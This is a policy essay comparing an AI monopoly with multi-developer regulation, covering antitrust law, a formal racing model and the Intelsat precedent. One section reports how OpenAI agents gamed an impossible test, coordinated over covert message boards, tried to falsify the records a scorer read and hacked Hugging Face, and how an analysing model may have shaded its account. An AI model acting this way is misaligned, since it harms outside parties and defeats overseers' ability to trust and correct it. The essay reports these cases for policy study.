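Foreign developers are a bigger problem. According to the OECD, the United States and China produce the overwhelming majority of leading models, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American franchise could not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from training models. The government could forbid Americans to use those models, but people can copy them like any other file. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Enforcing a ban would therefore mean checking what ordinary businesses, and eventually individuals, were running on their own machines.

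Open-weight models can do real damage even when they are behind the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. AISI warns that once a developer releases a dangerous model with open weights, the risk of misuse is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. American rules still barely address this risk. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

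Foreign competition would also limit how long the monopoly could pause. If open-weight developers abroad are four months behind and keep up their pace, a six-month pause would leave them two months ahead. If they are ten months behind, the monopoly would still be four months ahead when it resumed. Followers might also slow down during the pause, since they learn from the leader's published research and can train on its models' answers. Several American companies pausing together would face the same limit, so replacing them with one wouldn't allow a longer pause.

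The government would have the best chance of enforcing the monopoly by controlling the supply of advanced chips, because it would have far fewer companies to watch. But chip controls could also support a licensing system with several developers, and they would do little about models that people had already downloaded.

This assessment would change if a strong feedback loop put one developer so far ahead that followers needed years to catch up. Far fewer outsiders could then do comparable work, and the hard part would again be supervising the leader. A government could prepare by writing rules now that become stricter as a developer's lead grows, without banning competition in the meantime.

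## Several AI developers under partial rules in 2026

A monopoly over frontier AI would replace the current arrangement, in which several American companies build frontier models under a voluntary accord, a few state laws and occasional federal orders. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), the agents broke into another company's computers. There is now some evidence of how well this arrangement detects dangerous work and what happens afterwards.

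### The accord and the state laws

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor should check it too. Independent members of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure staff fix any problems.

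The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

An outside auditor could help people see what a company is doing and judge its work. But the auditor would report to the company's own board, and if the board ignored a warning, the accord would not give anyone in government the power to act. American nuclear reactor operators also inspect one another confidentially, but a federal regulator can shut their reactors down.

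The state laws are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported all three laws.

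These laws rely on developers to notice problems. The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. All but one of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that broke into a company without hurting anyone met that definition.

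### Two interventions in one summer

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards ("jailbreak" them). The ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

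The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that officials probably relied on a 2018 export law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

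Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established rules to follow. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that the government ended the export control order on 30 June. Anthropic added safeguards against cyberattacks and said it would let federal reviewers test future models before release. An executive order earlier in June had sought only voluntary access to frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*.

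OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It released the models to the public on 9 July, after talks with officials and testing with the Commerce Department. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), Altman calls the talks collaborative but does not explain what the company changed.

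The government was therefore able to stop a frontier model within a day. Competition probably made this easier, because Anthropic's customers could use OpenAI's or Google's models in the meantime.

Competition also made it easier to question the order. Anthropic argued that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, which outside researchers could test by trying the same techniques on those models. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that it was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. A government that supervises several developers can favour some over others. It could also treat a monopoly unfairly, but there would be no other developer's treatment to compare.

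### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to work alone and use only one specified weakness to break into its target program. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents given impossible problems looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate correct answers without solving the problems.

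The agents also wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Many therefore tried to alter those records or learn how the scorer worked. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly for this reason. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools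 raised an alarm on 19 July. The company found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and took responsibility on 21 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Warning signs had appeared earlier. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June some gained full control of the software store. During one training run, OpenAI had also rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have taught them to do it more, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The company therefore had some of the necessary information, but nobody acted on it in time.

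The government's review of GPT-5.6 did not prevent the attack either. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July, the day after agents set up the main message board. About 5% of the agents involved ran on one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the hacking test. The rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A supervisor that checked only finished products would have had no reason to examine the research model.

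OpenAI's competitors could not see its internal tests, so they did not expose the attack. Hugging Face would have had the same chance of catching a monopolist's agents, so having several developers did little to help detect this attack.

Competitors were more useful after the attack. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident. A scandal at one company gives the others a reason to search their own records, and lets outsiders ask whether the problem is common. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, and warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He runs a competitor and was arguing for a slowdown, but he also acknowledged Anthropic's incidents.

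State officials began investigating in August, when Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Outside investigators on the company's terms

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

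The visitors learned much that OpenAI might not have published on its own. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they needed better data, and they substantially revised their findings each time.

But OpenAI controlled the terms. It chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later break-in to its own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, why the safeguards had failed, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also could not run the research model that did most of the damage.

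Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than thirty working years to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI to analyse them, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often judged the agents too favourably, and they could not rule out that it had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

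A monopoly would not solve this problem, because a single developer could run as many agents as five developers do now, and investigators would still need AI they could trust to read the records.

METR has since asked for wider access in such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A law could require this access from any number of developers. Embedded evaluators would go further because they would already be inside the company when something went wrong. They might have asked about the message boards in May, and they could have watched a research model that no release review would cover. But Anthropic's arrangement with such evaluators is voluntary, so the company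 can change it.

### Whether staff can speak up

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else. If they can easily find another job in the same field, they have less to lose by reporting it. The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI is a useful test of this argument.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak as saying that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising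 safety concerns.

Outsiders have not seen the messages, so they cannot tell who is right. OpenAI could have had good grounds, since a company building dangerous technology has to protect some information even from friendly evaluators. But an evaluator depends on staff who feel free to talk, and the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Discouraging disagreement could do harm even if OpenAI was right about the rules.

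The three researchers can look for work at several other frontier laboratories. Under a monopoly they would have had to leave frontier development, much as critics of the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety research had few other places to go. Competition therefore makes speaking up less risky, though not safe. Confidentiality agreements still bind people after they change jobs, and another laboratory may hesitate to hire someone whom a competitor accused of mishandling secrets. Colleagues who stay may also decide to say less.

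California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators, such as METR, among those to whom staff can safely report. Legislators could close this gap by protecting anyone who answers an approved evaluator's questions. This protection would be useful while there are several developers, and it would become essential if there were only one.

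### Three plans for a supervisor

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a body to supervise frontier AI. None proposed a monopoly, under which at least two of the three companies could have gone out of business.

Amodei's June plan follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. Independent testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government authorised and inspected.

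Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favors a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. In his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the AI industry would pay for most of the body's work. Developers would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

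Hassabis would define a frontier model by its test scores, regardless of how much computing it used. This definition would cover an efficient model like Kimi K2.5, which a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. But a developer learns a model's scores only after training it, so the rule would not help a supervisor prevent a dangerous training run. A supervisor could use a computing threshold for permission to train and test scores for permission to release.

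Sam Altman wants an international forum to set AI standards and offer AI to the countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). One of his examples for the forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. He hopes the forum would also restrain unsafe racing between laboratories. SiliconANGLE points out that an inspector can visit an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports common standards if governments and civil society help write them and somebody can enforce them.

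By November, Amodei wanted binding rules on development as well as release. In his second essay on pacing, he calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and giving the government power to block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

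These proposals would cover most of the enforcement tasks without granting any company a monopoly. Embedded evaluators would observe work inside the companies, testers would assess the models, and a regulator could stop a release or a training run. Finding small or hidden developers would remain difficult. Hassabis' rules could apply to foreign and open-weight models too, but only in the American market.

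### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

A joint pause is risky under the Sherman Act because it is an agreement to limit output. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they normally treat agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

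The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers. They then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it to a set level.

In the loosest version, each company decides for itself whether to stop. This raises little legal concern because the companies have made no agreement, but a company that expects the others to continue might not stop.

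A formal pact carries much more legal risk. If one company's model fails a test and two others have promised to stop as well, the customers of those two lose products that may have passed every test, because three competitors agreed to withhold them. The customers could sue as a group, and American antitrust law triples the damages, so a loss of $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion.

In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. The companies make no direct promises to each other. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might see the contracts as a single agreement. The auditor could instead stop only the company whose model had failed. That should be safer legally, but the other companies could use the pause to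 get ahead, which is what the failing company fears.

A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would not want to go through years of litigation to find out. Promising to meet and discuss common safety standards, as the companies did in the White House accord, should be less risky because it does not commit anyone to withhold a product.

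The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked the public for views on new guidance about cooperation between competitors, and several replies raised AI safety. Guidance would reassure AI developers about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general could still sue. A Senate bill, S. 5105, contains a narrow exemption from antitrust law. An exemption would let companies cooperate, but each could still refuse, and a single leading developer's refusal might prevent a pause.

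A monopoly would avoid the legal problem, but today's developers could not simply merge to form one, since antitrust law also forbids mergers that substantially reduce competition. Congress would almost certainly have to authorise the monopoly. If it was willing to do that, it could instead adopt the remedy Felstead considers cleanest, a legal duty to pause that binds every frontier developer.

Hassabis' standards body might offer a middle course. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given a federal agency the power to supervise them. A body that coordinated AI slowdowns under similar federal supervision might get the same protection. A purely voluntary body probably would not, so his plan for coordinating slowdowns depends on legal authority he would postpone.

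### Who would gain from the rules

Critics worry that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them. Axios points out that a complicated approval process would be much harder for a new company than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf also objects to letting Amodei set the industry's pace.

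If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. New York's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt the smaller company and limit the burden to 4% for the smallest company covered. But a revenue threshold also exempts a developer with a very capable model and few customers, so it protects newcomers partly by leaving some risks unregulated.

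The companies mainly reply that their proposals cover only the most capable models. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. Amodei says critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture even when it supported well-considered rules. He also opposes weakening liability, which is some evidence of good faith, because a company that only wanted protection would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits in return for accepting regulation.

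Sacks' charge would be hard to prove by Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Self-policing also gives the leading companies a great deal of influence, since they choose how to carry out their own promises. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's position on state laws and liability but criticises Anthropic for doing too little. He thinks that even the best practices it hopes others will copy are far from adequate.

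The danger of entrenchment would be greatest in the industry-funded body. If three developers paid most of its costs, it might hesitate to fail their models. Those developers could also use the prestige of being designated a "Frontier Lab" to attract customers. Hassabis suggests putting independent experts on the board and having the body develop its own secret tests. Congress could also set the fees by law, so that a company could not reduce its payments after an unwelcome result.

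Whether a rule favours the leading companies or newcomers depends on its details. A long and expensive approval process would mostly burden newcomers. If companies had to wait before using their strongest model to help build the next one, the burden would fall mostly on the leaders, because they have the strongest models and the most to gain from using them.

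## Proposals for a single AGI project

Several companies would still build frontier AI under the supervisors that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman proposed in 2026. Others want to put all the work in one organisation, so that nobody has to persuade competitors to slow down. Supporters of this idea disagree about who should own the organisation, whether anyone else could lawfully do the same work, and who could overrule it.

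### The main versions

The best-known proposal is a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The government would offer long-term contracts to leading AI and data-centre companies. The commission wanted to speed up development. Its programme would not have been a monopoly, because it did not ask Congress to ban competitors. To create a monopoly, a government would have to merge the existing laboratories or close all but one.

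Public ownership changes who controls the companies but not necessarily how many there are. A government could buy Anthropic and OpenAI and let them keep competing. It could also merge them and ban everyone else from frontier development, but that would be a regulated monopoly only if a separate supervisor could overrule the managers.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Like the atomic authority that American consultants proposed in 1946, it would have the sole right to do dangerous work but no obvious outside inspector, because the governments running it would also be checking it.

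Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a 2026 proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls for a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them and could check that the new model would be unable to automate much AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models.

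The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Choosing the developer, deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding governments. Every founding government would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. This would make the project unusually easy to stop, but a single government could threaten to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

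If the project hired only one company, that company would be close to a regulated monopoly, with a board of governments able to refuse its models. But member countries would share the profits in proportion to their investment, so the people deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy would represent shareholders.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe a narrower version in Forethought's note on a single Western project. One organisation would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. It would have to give many companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and those companies would adapt the models and compete for customers. With an outside supervisor, this would be a regulated monopoly in the strict sense. Some countries organise electricity similarly, with one regulated company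 running the wires and many others selling the power.

The division between training and adapting a model was clearer when Hadshar and Davidson first published the idea in 2024. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later training that rewards it for solving problems, and OpenAI's agents may have learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment at this stage. The exclusive right would therefore have to cover large runs of later training too, or a company could turn a base model that had passed every test into a dangerous one. But each extension of the right would leave other companies fewer ways to make their products different.

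### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal argument for having fewer developers. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

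When µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and any of them can get ahead by cutting safety. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the winner.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

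Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning itself is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

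s = µ/(en)

With n teams, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), or complete safety (s = 1) if the formula gives at least 1. If µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, and there is no disaster. Five teams choose s = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five would probably lose anyway, so it risks less by being careless.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The equilibrium becomes

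s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, because they can't win otherwise.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, matters. The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If the second team accepts defeat, the leader has a 40% chance of success, which the second team values at 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety to overtake the leader.

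The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ, the importance of skill, passes about 3.8. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

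In the model, the race is also more dangerous when developers have information about progress than when they have none. This counts against having developers publish more about their progress, although a supervisor could collect the same information without showing it to competitors. In 2026 developers publish test scores within days of finishing an AI model, so the bottom row of the table is probably the most realistic. The leaders' scores are often nearly tied, and the model predicts that developers in an exact tie take no precautions. Actual developers do take precautions, partly because customers, courts and their own staff would punish them for a disaster, but the model doesn't include these penalties.

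The model also can't show that a monopoly is safe, because it assumes that a lone team, with nobody to race, chooses complete safety. Neither the Atomic Energy Commission nor Rocky Flats had a domestic competitor, yet the Commission neglected safety research and Rocky Flats polluted its neighbours' land.

Merging the American companies would still leave at least two teams, because China would have at least one. Suppose a race between five teams with enmity (e) of 0.5 becomes one between two national projects that regard each other's victory as a disaster, raising e to 1. With µ = 1 and everyone's capability known, the chance of disaster is 67% both before and after the merger, because the greater enmity cancels the benefit of having fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, but also building trust between nations and sharing discoveries, which would reduce enmity directly.

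A law could also change how careful each team is (s) without changing the number of teams (n). If a supervisor could make every team choose s = 1, the number of teams would make no difference in the model. The argument for a monopoly is therefore strongest if nobody can measure how careful a developer has been, but then a supervisor could not tell whether the monopoly was careful either.

### One Western project or several

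Hadshar and Davidson distinguish racing with China from racing among American companies, and they are much less sure that a merger would reduce the former. Combining all the American companies' chips could speed up the American project, but this might reduce racing, because a project with a longer lead can slow down later without losing it. If the merger extended a six-month lead to a year, for instance, the project could spend more of that time testing its most dangerous models.

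But China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, which might shrink the American lead. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off their supply of chips. An American merger would therefore lengthen the lead only if China responded weakly and the new organisation's bureaucracy did not use up the time saved by merging.

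Theft of model weights is the other large uncertainty. One project would have fewer security systems for an attacker to break into, more money to protect them, and probably help from American intelligence agencies. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder. A very large project could be less secure than several small ones, because it would have more buildings and employees. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but would attract more determined attempts, and they can't say which matters more. They expect a merger to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

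Some readers of the note thought this was too generous to the case for several projects. If the laboratories have similar models, a thief needs to steal from only the one with the worst security. If each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Merging them would increase the risk only if the single project were more than about four times as likely to be robbed as each of the five. This slightly overstates the benefit of merging, since the laboratory with the worst security may not have the best model. But it suggests that a government that keeps several developers should set one high security standard for all of them, which Hadshar and Davidson think it could do.

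Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure several laboratories, or to regulate racing between them. China might respond less to a merger than they expect. The risk from AI that escapes human control might outweigh the risk from people who abuse it. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and note that many others put it higher. Someone who thought it was 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

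One analysis of a merger listed bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it would shorten the lead over China. A reader who thought safety research needed more time replied that slowing AI down was the main advantage of merging. He pointed to nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government money for decades and, in his view, left the alternatives underfunded. Another reader answered that fusion had needed better magnets and materials, so the field may have become centralised because it was hard.

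The breakup of AT&T is firmer evidence that a monopoly slows invention. But slower progress helps safety only if safety work does not slow down too. The writers replied to the reader that they objected to bureaucracy that made a project slower and less competent at everything. They would rather have a capable project that slowed down on purpose at the most dangerous stage.

Another objection, a political one, was that a government might choose a reckless person to run its only AGI project, leaving no other laboratory to do better. Hadshar and Davidson think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. They would like to see work on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several, such as ways to stop anyone from training secret loyalties into a model.

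They also propose ways to stop one company from getting too far ahead without a merger. The leader could be required to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing behind its best one, or to offer cheap access to models close to its best. These rules would limit the leader's power, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues they would make racing worse, because a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. Selling the weights would also put them on more computers, where more people could steal them.

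### Intelsat and Comsat

MacAskill took much of his plan from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as a useful addition to the usual models for an AGI project (the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory) because satellites and AGI are both mainly commercial. The report claims only that Intelsat may be a workable model for a joint AGI project, not that such a project is a good idea.

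The American side of Intelsat was a regulated monopoly. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962) created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private, for-profit company. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of it and elected six of its fifteen directors. Other shareholders, none of whom could own more than a tenth, elected another six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No telephone company could vote for more than three candidates, which limited AT&T's influence.

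Several parts of the government supervised Comsat. The FCC controlled its prices, approved the technical design of the satellites and made sure it bought equipment through competitive bidding. Comsat had to tell the State Department about its negotiations with foreign governments. If it broke the law or acted against the purposes of the Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. Congress also allowed for other satellite systems if the national interest required them, so it could end the monopoly without taking over the company.

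The FCC was very slow to control prices. Comsat filed its first ones in May 1965 and the FCC didn't decide on them until 1975, as MacKinnon (1977), in *Communications Satellite Corp. v. F. C. C*, a federal appeals court's opinion, recounts. Comsat kept the money it had collected in the meantime. The FCC set its return by assuming that it had borrowed 45% of its money at 10.2% and raised the rest from shareholders who deserved 11.3%:

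0.45 × 10.2% + 0.55 × 11.3% = 10.8%

Comsat had chosen not to borrow, but shareholders expect higher returns than lenders do, and the FCC did not want customers to pay extra for that choice. Comsat could earn a return of up to 11.8% if it found savings, but it thought its shareholders deserved at least 15%.

Comsat and the FCC also disagreed about what belonged in the rate base. Comsat wanted to include a $25 million reserve for failed launches, but the FCC refused because the company could have arranged to borrow the money in an emergency. The FCC also wanted to exclude Comsat's laboratories, worth more than $16 million, because their research helped other businesses as well as the customers paying for it. MacKinnon upheld the decision on the reserve but rejected the one on the laboratories, since the FCC's main excuse was that the cost would be difficult to divide. An AI monopoly would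 cause the same dispute on a far larger scale, because its research improves every product that uses the model.

In 1988 the FCC ordered Comsat to refund earnings above its limit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Memorandum For The Federal Respondents*. Price control had not been quick or easy, even with a detailed charter and only one firm to watch.

Intelsat began in August 1964 with a temporary agreement between the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system. The United States started with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%, so it could block anything. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, which gave the Europeans a say. If the Europeans held up a budget, contract or launch for 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, exactly the combined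 share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in April 1965, and Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival system, which started in 1971, stayed small.

The Americans got early control of Intelsat in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped their share of the votes at 40%, and Comsat gave up management over the next six years. Forethought considers the temporary agreement a strength because it let the members start quickly. MacAskill's plan would likewise expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that people might design better permanent institutions once AGI could help them.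 But the United States gave up control of Intelsat when satellites were becoming ordinary. A country whose AGI project was growing more powerful every month would have much less reason to keep such a promise.

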